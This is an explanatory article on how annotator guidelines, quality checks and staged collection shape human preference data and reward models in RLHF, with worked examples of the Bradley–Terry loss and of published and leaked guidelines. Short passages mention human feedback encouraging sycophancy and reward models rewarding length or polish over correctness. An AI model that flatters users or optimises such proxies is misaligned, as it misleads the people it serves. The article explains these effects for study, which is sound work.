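# Annotator guidelines, quality assurance and staged curricula in human preference data

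## How human judgments become training data

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about a language model's answers. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama use these records to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. Most of the judgments come from annotators (also called labelers or raters), whom developers pay to write answers or compare model answers. Annotators follow written guidelines on what makes an answer better and how to settle conflicts between criteria. Quality assurance means checking the annotators and their work before training. A staged curriculum is a planned order, usually from simple to hard, for collecting the data or training the model.

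Developers need such data because a language model does not reliably answer questions after pre-training. At that stage it has learned to continue text by predicting the next piece in a huge collection of documents. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, compares how two models complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, straight from pre-training, supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a string of unrelated dates. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same pre-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The training that separates the two models is called post-training.

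Its first stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written example answers. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the book, explains that developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss counts only the words of the answer, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them. Later instruction tuning followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors and tuning the model on roughly 13,000 prompts with written answers.

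An example answer shows the model one good response but not which other responses are worse. It is also slow to write. Comparisons of two answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. When Meta's staff checked 180 examples by hand for *Llama 2* (2023), they also found that the tuned model's answers were often as good as those annotators had written, so the company moved more of its annotation effort to comparisons.

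### One comparison, from screen to loss

Suppose an annotator types the prompt "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" and sees two answers side by side. Answer A explains in two sentences that air pressure is lower at altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta cooks more slowly. Answer B is longer and friendlier and ends with a list of tips, but it wrongly gives the boiling point as higher. The guidelines for this invented project put correctness above tone, so the annotator picks A and marks it "better", the second of four strengths. The resulting data is a preference pair, which contains the prompt, A as the chosen answer, B as the rejected answer, and the strength of the preference.

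The pair then goes into the training of a reward model. This is a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Say that at this point in training it gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7. To turn the two scores into a prediction about the annotator, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

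P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator really made:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = −log 0.62 = 0.47

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

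| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The bottom row shows the same pair with B recorded as the chosen answer because of a misclick. Each label pushes on the score gap by one minus the probability the model gave the chosen answer, which is 0.38 for the correct label and 0.62 for the mistaken one. A reward model that is already roughly right therefore changes most in response to labels that contradict it. Some of those labels are errors and others are important corrections to the model, but the formula treats both the same way.

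Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters. Adding ten points to both would change nothing, which is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores to make the annotators' own written answers average zero. The "chosen" answer is not necessarily correct. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that both answers in a pair may be wrong and that the model can still learn from a sound judgment of which is less wrong.

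The annotator's reason for a choice does not enter the loss. Our annotator chose A because its physics was right, but A was also shorter and plainer. From this pair alone, a reward model could as easily learn to favour short, plain answers. Guidelines influence the model only through the patterns they produce across many thousands of choices. If correct answers in the data also tend to be long, confident or neatly formatted, the model's scores can track those features instead of correctness.

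### Rankings, ratings and preference strength

A rating is a score for one answer on its own, such as four out of five. A ranking puts two or more answers to the same prompt in order. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. Developers can also turn ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the length of a ranking. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all these pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step prevented this. Thirty-six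 pairs from one ranking provide much less information than 36 independent judgments, so a dataset's size in pairs can overstate how much human judgment it contains.

Preference strength is how much better the annotator judges the chosen answer to be. Five-point scales run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer. Llama 2 annotators chose from four levels: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure.

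Many developers drop the strength before training and keep only chosen and rejected. *Llama 2* describes putting it into the loss as a margin, a number m that the score gap has to overcome:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With an m of 1, the loss on the pasta pair rises from 0.47 to 0.97, and training pushes the two scores further apart than it would without the margin. Lambert recounts that Meta later removed the margin because the gains shrank at scale. For its next generation of models, Meta used preference strength to filter the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training only on pairs whose chosen answer was "significantly better" or "better" and discarding the near-ties.

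Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as the annotator in 80.7% of test pairs where the annotator had marked the strongest preference, but in only 54.7% of those marked with the weakest, which is barely better than chance. The reward model may miss fine distinctions that annotators saw, or the annotators' choices on near-ties may have been close to random. Both are probably true, and the accuracy figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

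### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the chat model. The chat model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In InstructGPT this algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The quantity to maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

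where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of answers have moved from those of the instruction-tuned model, and β sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the chat model could drift towards unusual text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

This step uses the reward model in place of annotators, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The annotators who supplied training data also judged the results. This would be a serious weakness on its own, but a separate group that had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues describe the outcome as alignment with the preferences of a specific group, mostly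 their labelers and researchers, and not with human values at large.

Reward models are also used for rejection sampling. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used the one the reward model scored highest as an example for instruction tuning. Preference judgments therefore also shape the instruction-tuning data, even though instruction tuning nominally comes before the preference stage.

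Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the optimal solution to the RLHF objective implies a score for every answer. This score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving the answer to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the implied scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the chat model directly on preference pairs.

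If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of answer A by 3 and lowered that of B by 2, the implied gap is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, and the loss is again 0.47. But the gap is also 0.5 if the log-probability of A has fallen by 1 and that of B by 6. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* that the DPO loss can go down while the answer annotators chose becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap.

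Both methods work best when the answers being compared resemble what the model currently writes. On-policy data are judgments of answers from the current version of the model in training, or from a closely related one. The Llama 2 team collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Developers therefore have to keep collecting preference data as the model changes.

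### Who does the work, and three things called a curriculum

The developer decides how the model should behave and trains it. It usually hires a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators, and the two agree on the guidelines before collection starts. Annotators write and compare text. Reviewers, who may work for either company, recheck a share of the annotators' work. Quality checks also include a screening test before hiring, calibration (practice and feedback that bring judgments into line with the guidelines), inspection of each batch as it arrives, and filtering of the finished data. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, in which data arrive weekly for six weeks and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

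Order enters this process in three separate places, and people use the word "curriculum" for each of them.

- Annotators learn the task in some order, for example with clear-cut practice items before ambiguous ones.
- In staged collection, the developer asks for simple prompts first and harder ones in later batches.
- Training order is the sequence in which the model sees finished preference pairs.

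The pasta question could be a practice item in an annotator's first week. It could also belong to an early batch of data collection because it depends on a single fact, or come early in a training run because one answer is clearly better. A project can do any one of these without the others. For example, a developer can collect data in stages and then shuffle all the pairs before training. Evidence that one kind of ordering helps is therefore not evidence that the other two do. Staged collection is especially hard to judge from a developer's own account, because with on-policy data the later batches have both harder prompts and answers from a better model.

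### What human judgments are still for in 2026

Annotators now share the work of judging answers with two substitutes. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers. The best-known early version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model picks the answer that better fits a written list of principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that an AI judge does, after which training can proceed as before. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces preference judgments with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

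Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that a human preference judgment costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic biases into the data. This is a useful first guess, but people share biases too, and human feedback is known to encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user.

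Models now write most of the answers used in instruction tuning. In 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* already described most of its post-training data as model-generated. People still write examples for tasks that models have not mastered, such as professional work in healthcare and law, and they write many of the prompts. Preference data still comes from both people and models. Academic studies find AI labels about as good as human labels on chat tasks, but later work that tested a broader range of skills got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Lambert reports that leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

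*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, also describes human feedback as still central to post-training, alongside synthetic data from written specifications. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as relying heavily on RLHF and disclosing little about the process. These are informed descriptions of common practice, not measurements, and the mix of human and AI judgments in the newest models is not public.

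Developers have never disclosed much about their preference data, and they now disclose less. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons with its early work in 2022, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal, found no figures for how much data the company collected later. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them; the largest recent public sets are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. OpenAI published the InstructGPT labelling instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert links to a surviving copy in *Lecture 8*. The lecture also describes the path from specification to data to behaviour as largely unaudited, in that outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the guidelines its annotators received.

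## What the instructions tell annotators to prefer

Developers published some of their annotation guidelines alongside research papers, mostly in 2022 and 2023. Others became public when vendors left files unsecured or journalists obtained them. Most of the guidelines tell annotators to prefer answers that are helpful, accurate and safe, but they differ on what to do when an answer cannot be all three.

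### Guidelines that developers published

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, which can mean answering the question the user meant to ask instead of the one they typed. It doesn't ramble or assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful summary adds nothing that is missing from the source text, and a truthful reply doesn't accept a question's false premise. Harm covers physical, psychological and social injury to people, and damage to property and the environment.

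The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Annotators could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law, therapy or lending. If two answers were harmful in different ways, annotators were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the people affected, or mark a tie if that was unclear. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that annotators ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

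But OpenAI used this order of priorities only for the final evaluations. While collecting training data, it had asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first, and it left for later work the harder question of when a model should refuse. The printed instructions are therefore a better guide to how annotators graded InstructGPT than to how it was trained. As one would expect from that training, the finished model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

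From the start, Meta asked the annotators who wrote example answers for Llama 2 to make them informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. Answers could not promote or enable crime, danger to the user or others, abusive behaviour, or sexually explicit material. For risky prompts, Meta told annotators to deal with any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible.

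Meta had annotators compare answers for helpfulness in one set of tasks and for safety in another, so detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful in the first and unsafe in the second. Meta then trained a separate reward model on each set. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score if the prompt belonged to the safety set or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta's engineers used this rule to resolve conflicts between helpfulness and safety that OpenAI had left to annotators to resolve case by case.

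DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replaced the general question with many narrow ones for Sparrow, a dialogue model from 2022. It wrote 23 rules, including bans on threatening statements, on financial advice and on pretending to have a human identity. Annotators received one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and rated how clearly it had done so. Annotators can decide more easily whether an answer gives financial advice than whether it is harmless. But the rule writers have to foresee everything that matters, and an answer can obey all 23 rules and still be useless. DeepMind also collected ordinary preferences between answers, which can reflect faults that no rule covers.

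In 2022, Anthropic instead mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Its stated aim was to test training methods, not to define the words. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of the role of annotators, quotes the company's hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on cost as a smaller, more strictly checked dataset. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately, as Meta did a year later. In the harmlessness task, annotators tried to provoke bad answers and picked the more harmful of two.

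In February 2023 OpenAI published part of the guidelines it gave to people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for pornography and, on a touchy subject such as racism, to describe other people's viewpoints without judging a group to be good or bad.

Both companies now publish much longer accounts of how their models should behave. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended researchers and AI trainers to use the text as guidelines for creating RLHF data, and that parts of it came from documentation already in use. This was a plan for the first version, so it doesn't establish what contractors read today. Anthropic said that Claude itself uses the constitution published in January 2026 to write training conversations and rank possible answers, so a model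 does part of the work that annotators do with guidelines.

### Guidelines that leaked from vendors

The vendor Surge AI left an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" open to anyone with the link. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge told its workers that most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. It also told them that if they kept marking answers as unsafe when they personally thought the answers were fine, they were probably misreading the rules or overthinking.

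Surge taught the boundary through pairs of similar requests:

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| How do I break into an office building? | How do people break into office buildings? (in general terms only) |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how types of gun compare |
| An essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda | A good joke about gay people (if it isn't insulting) |

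Surge also gave reasons, noting that a user who asks for the joke may want harmless humour, and supplied an inoffensive example about French fries. Examples like these show where a line falls better than a definition of harm does. They also show how much can depend on wording, since replacing "I" with "people" turns a refusal into an answer. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that annotators have to work out whether a prompt comes from curiosity or from dangerous intentions. The burglary pair uses the wording of the question as a sign of intention. Limiting the answer to general terms gives some protection against a burglar who rephrases the question. Futurism, an online magazine, objected that a ban on encouraging anything "illegal" is itself vague, because laws differ between countries.

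The instructions set fixed rules for some topics. Surge prohibited medical advice in all cases and supplied a disclaimer to use instead. Claims that AI would take over the world counted as unrelated to safety.

Surge responded that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. But the document was last updated in July 2024, a year before Inc.'s report, and it addressed the workers directly. Inc. names Google and OpenAI as Surge clients but does not tie the guidance to any model. Futurism mentions Anthropic's Claude as a model that Surge's contractors train, but that is not evidence that these rules shaped Claude.

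Scale AI, a competing vendor, was stricter than Surge about personal opinions. It told contributors not to use their own judgment about what was harmful, according to project documents that Business Insider reported on. At Surge, a worker who felt an answer was fine could treat that as a reason to reread the rules.

Vendors can also write instructions without the developer's knowledge. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, which relays another Business Insider report, describes a Surge spreadsheet of websites for contractors to use or avoid. Contractors could use Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine* but not *The New York Times* or Reddit. Anthropic responded that Surge had made the list without its involvement and that it had learned of the list only that day. If so, someone who read only Anthropic's guidelines would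 have missed a rule about which sources to trust.

### Project Lily's three steps

The most recent leak concerns Project Lily, in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, drew on instruction guides, Slack channels, user prompts and the rating system. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and then works through three steps:

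1. Read the user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation and sometimes comes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user.
2. Summarise what the user wants ChatGPT to do.
3. Rate and critique a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated.

Writing the summary commits the contractor to one interpretation of the request, which could help explain disagreements. Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks, "Can you look at this?" A contractor who thinks the user wants proofreading will give a high rating to an answer that corrects the commas. Another, who thinks the user wants to know whether the letter is any good, will rate the same answer lower. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the two disagreed about the answer's quality, but the summaries would show that they had interpreted the request differently.

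One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which builds on Cox's reporting, adds that reviewers also look for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. ChatGPT may say it found some information, but it must not claim human experiences with phrases like "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Warmth can therefore conflict with honesty about being a machine. If a user's dog has died, "I know what that's like" might be the warmest line in the answer, but the reviewer would have to mark it down.

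The guide's definition of an excellent response includes accuracy, but Tech Times UK reports that reviewers do not grade it beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams check facts. If OpenAI trained on these ratings alone, its models could learn to favor a fluent answer with a subtle error over a clumsy correct one. Reviewers also have instructions to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns or personal information, so the hardest conflicts between helpfulness and harm may never reach the rating step.

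### One medical question under two sets of guidelines

Suppose a user writes, "I took paracetamol an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take ibuprofen as well?" In answer A, the assistant says that most adults can take the two together at normal doses, lists some people who should avoid ibuprofen or check first, such as those with stomach ulcers or kidney disease, and suggests asking a pharmacist if in doubt. In answer B, the assistant says it cannot give medical advice and recommends seeing a healthcare professional.

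Under Surge's guidance, annotators should prefer B even though A is correct. The ban on medical advice has no exceptions, and B nearly matches the disclaimer that Surge supplied.

An annotator using OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions would choose A, which is truthful and much more helpful. In a high-stakes field like medicine, extra helpfulness could not excuse even a small error, but A has none. OpenAI warned only against bad real-world advice. An annotator would also choose A under the earlier training rule, which put helpfulness first. Annotators following the two companies' guidelines would agree on B only if A were wrong, for example if it overstated the safe dose, and OpenAI's annotators were using its evaluation rule.

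Now suppose a developer combines labels from two teams, each following one of these documents. Call the share of labels that favour A *p*. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals that share, which happens when

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If each team supplies half the labels, the reward model gives the useful answer and the refusal the same score. If the team with OpenAI's instructions supplies 80%, the useful answer scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The developer's policy on medical questions would then depend on how much work it bought from each team. More careful annotators would not solve this, because the existing ones already followed their instructions correctly.

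### Whose judgment should the annotator give?

An annotator at Surge might believe A is the better answer and still be right to choose B. Whether that is a good arrangement depends on the annotator's role, and Coyne distinguishes three possible ones.

In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should choose what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the second, annotators provide evidence about something the designers don't know. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or the views of a community, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. In the third, annotators have authority. Because of who they are, their choice gives the designers a reason to act on it, even if the designers disagree.

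Authority is the least familiar of these roles. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature" and says that they must be a random or representative sample of the population and that the designers must have agreed to give them this power. Coyne answers the objection that annotators answer to the company that set up the process by pointing out that governments create independent agencies and then accept limits from them. That is possible in principle, but an agency usually has legal protection, whereas a vendor can drop an annotator from a project.

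Each role calls for a different kind of project:

| Role | Whom to select | Suitable question | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold items written by the designers; agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
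| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by gold items or agreement | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by gold items or agreement | Whatever rule is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

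The columns on checking and combining matter most in practice. If 60 of 100 annotators find a lyric offensive and 40 don't, the answer for a project measuring public opinion is 60%. Recording only the majority verdict discards the other 40 judgments, and removing those annotators for low agreement would falsify the result. If the question is instead whether a medicine is safe at a given dose, the same split means at least 40 people are wrong.

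Coyne argues that annotators cannot combine some roles. Their authority depends on independence from the designers, so a project that selects annotators for agreeing with the designers removes that authority. Extending the designers' judgment also tends to conflict with providing evidence about the world, because annotators cannot aim at two standards when these differ. The exception is when the designers simply want to get the facts right. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Juries, for example, can deserve obedience both because they tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

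Coyne advises splitting annotation by topic and giving each part the role that suits it. Tone can follow the designers' taste. Questions about medication doses need people who know the facts, questions about offensiveness need evidence of community standards, and questions about whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy need authority. Coyne accepts that someone still has to decide how much each part counts, but points out that a single combined project also involves weighing criteria against each other, only less visibly. Meta's engineers chose a weighting of this kind when they set a threshold of 0.15 for Llama 2.

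### Do real projects mix the roles?

Coyne finds inconsistent mixtures in much of the published work, with InstructGPT as a main example. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which is extension. But they also tested applicants on recognising sensitive speech and asked them which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which suggests to Coyne that they wanted independent evidence.

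The test only weakly supports the charge. The researchers had labelled the test material themselves and measured how often applicants agreed with their labels, as a project based on extension should. The self-assessment is a better example because it concerns knowledge that the researchers might lack. But it may fall under Coyne's own exception if the researchers wanted to recognise offence accurately. Coyne calls both this case and Anthropic's minor.

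InstructGPT's instructions contain a stronger example that Coyne does not use. In borderline cases that the written rules don't settle, OpenAI asked annotators which answer they would rather receive. A project that extends the designers' judgment should ask what OpenAI would prefer. OpenAI's question instead lets the annotators' own tastes into the data, which makes the researchers' statement about whose preferences they were training on less accurate.

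Coyne also criticises vague wording, quoting the request to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless. An annotator reading only that sentence could apply company policy, personal opinion or community standards. The full instructions are less vague because OpenAI defined all three words and ranked them, but they don't specify whose idea of harm should count when an annotator and OpenAI disagree. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree with one another, but offers no measurements to support this.

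Coyne criticizes Anthropic for relying on its crowdworkers' own understanding while also discussing hard cases with them on Slack, which diluted their judgment with the company's. Coyne concedes that these discussions may have been necessary to run the project. How much they mattered depends on whether staff were explaining the task or correcting workers' choices.

Mixing can work. Coyne classes Sparrow as a case of evidence because annotators report whether an answer broke a rule, but DeepMind wrote the rules. For example, DeepMind decided that Sparrow should not give financial advice, and annotators reported whether it had. It works here because it is clear who answers each question. Coyne describes a similar division in Constitutional AI, where designers choose the principles and a model applies them.

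The charge therefore holds better for the wording of instructions than for the selection of annotators. It also rests on a few research papers, which cannot show how common the problem is in commercial projects. The leaked guidelines give mixed support. Scale's ban on personal judgment fits extension, while Surge wanted workers to follow its rules but also to treat their own opinion as a hint that they had misread the rules. Project Lily separates style from fact-checking, much as Coyne recommends.

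The names for these roles also affect who takes the blame. If a company presents its annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public, some responsibility for a harmful answer seems to shift to them. But most of it stays with the company if it selected them for agreeing with its staff and overruled them when they didn't. Coyne calls this risk "responsibility laundering".

### From written rule to recorded choice

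Guidelines show what a company asked for at one moment. Tech Times UK, citing the 404 Media investigation, reports that one Project Lily reviewer complained that the rules constantly shift and frequently clash. A leaked copy may therefore match only some of the labels contractors produced. Even an officially published version can mislead, as with InstructGPT, where OpenAI changed its priorities between training and evaluation.

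Some instructions never enter the written guidelines. InstructGPT's researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, Anthropic had a Slack channel, and Project Lily has Slack channels too. A reply there can determine how everyone who reads it handles similar cases, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

Annotators may also misread a rule, forget it or quietly disagree with it. Developers use screening tests and manual review to catch this, but outsiders who have only the guidelines cannot tell how often it happens. To learn whether Surge's workers preferred the disclaimer to a correct answer about ibuprofen, outsiders would need the workers' labels and the version of the rules in force when each label was made.

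## How developers select annotators and review their work

Almost everything outsiders know about how developers test annotators and check their work comes from the developers' own papers. These papers describe a company's procedures but rarely report what would have happened without them.

Each kind of check suits some errors better than others:

| Check | What it is good for | Where it falls short |
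|---|---|---|
| Qualification test before hiring | Finding weak writers and people who misunderstand the guidelines | Carelessness that sets in later |
| Gold items, with answers fixed in advance | Finding people who guess or who judge differently from the developer | Mistakes in the answer key |
| Overlapping labels, from several annotators on one item | Finding individuals who differ from the rest, and unclear items | Biases that most annotators share |
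| Second review | Finding faults in a particular answer or label | Faults the reviewer isn't looking for |
| Adjudication, where discussion or a senior reviewer settles a dispute | Finding gaps in the guidelines | Items on which everyone agrees but is wrong |
| Removal of people or labels | Limiting the damage from persistently poor work | Honest disagreement and difficult items, which can look like poor work |

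### Llama 2's four entry tests

In an appendix to *Llama 2*, Meta describes how it chose annotators for a model it released in July 2023. Applicants took four tests:

| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language skills | Three timed parts on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first part to continue, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
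| Sensitive topics | 42 questions, including some on ranking answers and two on writing them | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| Quality judgments | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Answer writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

The language and answer-writing tests measured whether applicants could write well enough, while the other two mostly measured whether they judged as Meta did. Meta scored the quality judgments by comparing applicants' answers with those it had already collected from its own team. An applicant could therefore fail for sensible preferences that differed from the team's. Coyne considers such scoring a clear sign that a developer wants annotators to extend its own judgment.

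Meta doesn't report how many people applied or how many failed, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the quality-judgment test was.

### How Meta reviewed written answers

After the tests, a team of content managers reviewed the annotations by hand. They approved an answer only if it:

- was consistent with the earlier conversation
- followed the instructions in the prompt
- had no grammar, spelling or other writing errors
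- stayed clear of the harmful categories in the guidelines.

Reviewers could correct small faults and approve the answer. If an answer needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback on how to improve it. For example, a reviewer would presumably correct a misspelled word but send a vegetarian meal plan built around chicken back to the annotator.

The four criteria do not include factual accuracy, although annotators were asked in the guidelines to write truthful answers. Reviewers may have corrected factual errors they noticed, but a reviewer applying only the four criteria could approve a polite, well-written answer that gave the wrong boiling point for water.

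Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 written answers. It had set aside millions of examples from other organisations' datasets, and reports that its results improved notably with the smaller set. This is some evidence that quality matters more than quantity, but it doesn't show that the tests or the review caused the improvement. Meta thought the outside data was poorly suited to dialogue, so switching datasets changed the style of the examples as well as their number and the care taken over them.

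Meta also says that data from different annotation platforms and vendors could produce markedly different model performance, but it names no vendors and gives no figures. One vendor may have screened people better, or its annotators may have written longer answers or chosen more useful prompts. To find out, Meta could have given several vendors the same prompts and trained otherwise identical models on each vendor's data.

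Meta manually compared annotators' answers with the tuned model's on 180 examples, so the check didn't measure an error rate. If staff had checked a random sample of 180 examples for errors and found none, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all the examples had errors.

### Did these checks cover preference pairs?

Meta's description of the review fits written answers best, because a preference label has no spelling to correct. To check a label, a reviewer has to read both answers and repeat the comparison. *Decoding Alignment* treats the tests and the review as part of instruction tuning, and concludes that outsiders do not know whether people who compared answers had to take the tests.

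The tests probably applied to at least some of the annotators who compared answers. Meta says it used the tests to select people for its "different data collection tasks", and two of the four tests included ranking answers. The manual review is less likely to have covered the comparisons. Meta collected over 1.4 million of them, about 50 for every written answer, so checking each one by hand would have taken far more work than checking the written answers.

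Meta does describe one filter for preference pairs. In the safety tasks, annotators chose the better answer and also labelled which answers were safe. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. This rule removes misclicks, but it also removes the choices of annotators who deliberately preferred the unsafe answer, for example because the safe one was useless. The reward model's training data therefore leaves out their disagreement.

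### How much can a gold test show?

Suppose a project gives applicants 20 gold items with two possible answers each, and accepts anyone who gets at least 16 right. If an applicant has the same probability *p* of answering each item correctly, and the items are independent, then the chance of passing is

P(pass) = sum of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k) for k = 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k items are correct. For a guesser, *p* is 0.5 and all 1,048,576 possible answer sheets are equally likely. Only 6,196 of them have 16 or more correct answers, which is 0.6%. The table also shows a longer test with the same percentage pass mark.

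| True accuracy | Chance of getting 16 of 20 | Chance of getting 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% | almost zero |
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

Twenty items are enough to exclude almost all guessers, but not to separate mediocre annotators from good ones. About a quarter of annotators with 70% accuracy pass, and if the project allows three attempts with fresh items, more than half do. A hundred items would exclude nearly everyone at that level. The longer test makes little difference for annotators whose true accuracy is 80%, because that is the pass mark.

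Meta's quality-judgment test seems strict by the same calculation. An applicant who agreed with the team 90% of the time would score at least 27 out of 31 on about 81% of attempts, compared with 23% for one who agreed 80% of the time.

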